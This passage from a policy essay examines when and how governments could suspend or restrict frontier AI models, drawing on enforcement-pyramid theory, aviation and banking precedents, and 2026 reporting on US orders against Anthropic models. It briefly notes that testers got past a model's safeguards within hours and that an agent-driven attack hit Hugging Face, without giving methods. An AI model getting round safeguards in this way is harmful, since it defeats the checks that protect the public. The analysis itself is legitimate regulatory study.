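Political concerns can also stop officials from using a power they have. Anthropic had already filed confidentially for a public share offering when the June order arrived, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. The company went public in November, so a long shutdown would now also hurt ordinary shareholders. Leicht thinks the government and the developers depend on each other: the government needs the developers for its strategic lead and for the stock market, and the developers will accept a great deal of control to stay in the race. If so, officials may rarely need to order a shutdown because developers will agree to less drastic requests. But officials may also protect a developer whose failure would embarrass them.

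Suspending one model for a few weeks reduces a country's lead very little. Rivalry with China, the usual argument against stopping an American developer, therefore applies to a long halt of the whole industry rather than to a short suspension. Barnett, who wants governments to keep the option of restraint, accepts that a country slowing down alone risks falling behind, and concludes that lasting restraint needs international verification.

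In June, rivalry with China seems to have made officials more willing to act. A source told Semafor that the order was partly a response to suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos 5 (Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026)). American officials may therefore be quicker to stop a model that a foreign power could steal than one whose developer's carelessness endangers only the public.

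According to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026), the order was also the first export-control measure aimed at specific AI models. It stopped only one company, which is easier politically because customers can switch to competitors. But the order does little for safety if those competitors' models have the same dangerous ability. If no other model has it, the order removes a real danger, but officials will tend to find the shutdown harder to impose because customers have no comparable model to switch to.

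Singling out one developer can also discourage the others from cooperating. A lawyer who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg Government asked why any developer would work with the government on testing if the results could lead to such aggressive action. OpenAI cooperated two weeks later, so the effect cannot have been overwhelming, though OpenAI may have acted out of fear. Developers would probably resent a general standard less. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day in early December. These calls make it harder for the industry to oppose a shutdown power in principle, but each company may still fight an order against its own model.

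### When the first failure may be the catastrophe

Escalation suits violations that are frequent, visible and moderate. A mine inspector can start with a conversation about poor ventilation because it will probably not kill anyone before the next visit. If the first serious failure could kill thousands of people, the regulator may not get a later chance to punish it.

Ayres and Braithwaite's rule that enforcement starts at the base is a presumption that a regulator can set aside. Braithwaite sets a high bar for doing so, even for a nuclear plant, but other writers set it lower. In the article on really responsive regulation, Baldwin and Black thought a regulator may be right to go straight to the higher levels where the risk is potentially catastrophic. In *Smart Regulation* (1998), Neil Gunningham and Peter Grabosky pointed out that a nuclear plant might explode before the regulator had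 worked out how far up the pyramid to go. They made a similar exception where a regulator has only one chance to influence a firm. In such cases they preferred to apply several controls at once rather than in sequence.

These exceptions fit some AI risks well. If a developer is about to publish the weights of a model that helps people make biological weapons, the regulator has only one chance to stop it. A late safety report leaves the regulator more chances to act, so responding with a suspension would be wasting its authority.

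The American aviation regulator had the power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash, which killed 189 people in October 2018, but did not use it. Its analysts then estimated that the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed it. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the planes fly while Boeing worked on a repair. It grounded them only in March 2019, three days after a second crash killed 157 people.

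AI regulators would often have less evidence. O'Brien et al. explain that some risks appear only after release, because testers missed them or users made the model more capable, for example by connecting it to other software. Officials had approved Fable 5's release after helping to test it, according to a person close to Anthropic cited by Dawn. Yet a team at the UK's AI Security Institute found a way past its safeguards within a few hours of getting access (Wheatley, 2026, *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models*). The warning that led to the order came from Amazon, whose chief executive telephoned the treasury secretary, and a regulator can't count on getting such a warning.

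Reporting deadlines are also too long for some incidents. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about 60 hours, and even the stricter state laws normally allow 72 hours to report. A developer could have met that deadline and still reported the attack after it was over. California shortens its deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a break-in at a software company would not usually qualify.

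Acting earlier means acting on weaker evidence, so officials will often be wrong. Suppose that 2 per cent of new models would cause the $100 billion of damage in the earlier example, and that an early-warning test flags 90 per cent of those models and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Among 1,000 models, the test would flag 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so a flagged model would have about a 16 per cent chance of being dangerous. Officials should suspend a flagged model if suspension costs $2 billion, even though about five out of six suspensions would be unnecessary. If suspension costs $20 billion, they should look for a less drastic measure.

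A regulator that skips the lower layers of the enforcement pyramid should begin with a measure it can quickly reverse, and should not treat that measure as a punishment. Grounding an aircraft implies no guilt, and the manufacturer keeps talking to the regulator. An AI regulator could suspend a model on the same terms, return to persuasion while the developer fixed the problem, and save fines and prosecution for developers that had lied or refused to help.

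### Measures short of a shutdown

Officials are more likely to use a shutdown power if they have already tried a milder measure and know that customers will cope with the shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues suggest several ways for developers to restrict a released model, and a regulator could require most of them.

| Measure | What it does | Has a government tried it on a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
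| Throttling | Limits how much each customer can use the model | No known case |
| Limits on a capability | Blocks dangerous uses and leaves the rest | Only through negotiation, when Anthropic added a filter in June |
| Limits on customers | Restricts the model to an approved list | Yes, with Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Hold on the next release | Delays a new model and leaves existing ones alone | Yes, by request, with GPT-5.6 |
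| Time-limited order | Ends on a set date unless officials renew it | No; the FRONTIER Act proposes it |
| Wind-down plan | Prepares customers and the developer for a shutdown | No; large banks must have one |

Throttling works best against harms that need a lot of computing. Hundreds of agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and a strict limit on how many could run at once might have slowed them down. Throttling would not stop a single answer that explained how to make a pathogen, but a limit on that one capability could, and at low cost. If blocking a model's hacking abilities removed the $100 billion danger and cost customers $1 billion, a 1 per cent chance of the damage would be enough to justify it. However, such a limit works only if users can't get past the filter that enforces it, and the June dispute began because someone had got past a filter.

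Restricting who can use a model lets essential users keep it when officials consider it too dangerous to be available to everyone. O'Brien and his co-authors imagine a developer that limits how often customers can use a model but exempts emergency services and energy companies. The American government did something similar when it restored Mythos 5 to about 100 American organizations. According to Axios, the commerce secretary reserved the right to change the list "at any time". That made it hard for those organizations to rely on the model. Published criteria for getting on the list would have helped them and made favouritism easier to spot.

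A hold on the next release may be the most credible of the severe measures. Nobody depends on a model that isn't out yet, so a delay hurts the developer far more than the public. American officials have already used informal holds. Leicht reports that they stopped Anthropic from widening access to an earlier Mythos model and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. He expects officials to prolong such delays by taking longer over their tests. A written order with an end date would prevent that and give developers a definite penalty to fear and plan for. However, the developer could still use the new model internally.

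Wind-down plans come from banking. Since the financial crisis, large American banks have had to write "living wills" that explain how they could fail without causing others to fail. Regulators can reject a weak plan and penalize the bank. In December 2016, they barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking units and buying certain kinds of subsidiary until it fixed its plan, which it did within months. This was a painful sanction from the middle of the enforcement pyramid, and it also made the top sanction easier to use.

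A frontier developer's plan could list the customers that would be in danger if a model stopped, name a fallback for each, and set out how to cut off every cloud provider and secure the weights. O'Brien and his co-authors recommend arranging fallbacks and warning customers in contracts about possible restrictions. They concede that developers have financial and legal reasons to avoid restricting their models, and that those who do restrict them may lose ground to less careful competitors. A legal duty on all developers would remove that disadvantage. The AI Kill Switch Act would make developers build the off switch, which is only part of such a plan.

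Officials may not follow a plan even when they have one. In March 2023, the Swiss authorities had a plan to wind down Credit Suisse but feared that using it would set off a wider crisis, so they arranged for UBS to buy the bank. AI regulators could reduce that kind of fear by rehearsing a shutdown. A developer could move a small share of its customers to an older model for a day and see what broke, whereas a bank can't practise its own failure on real depositors.
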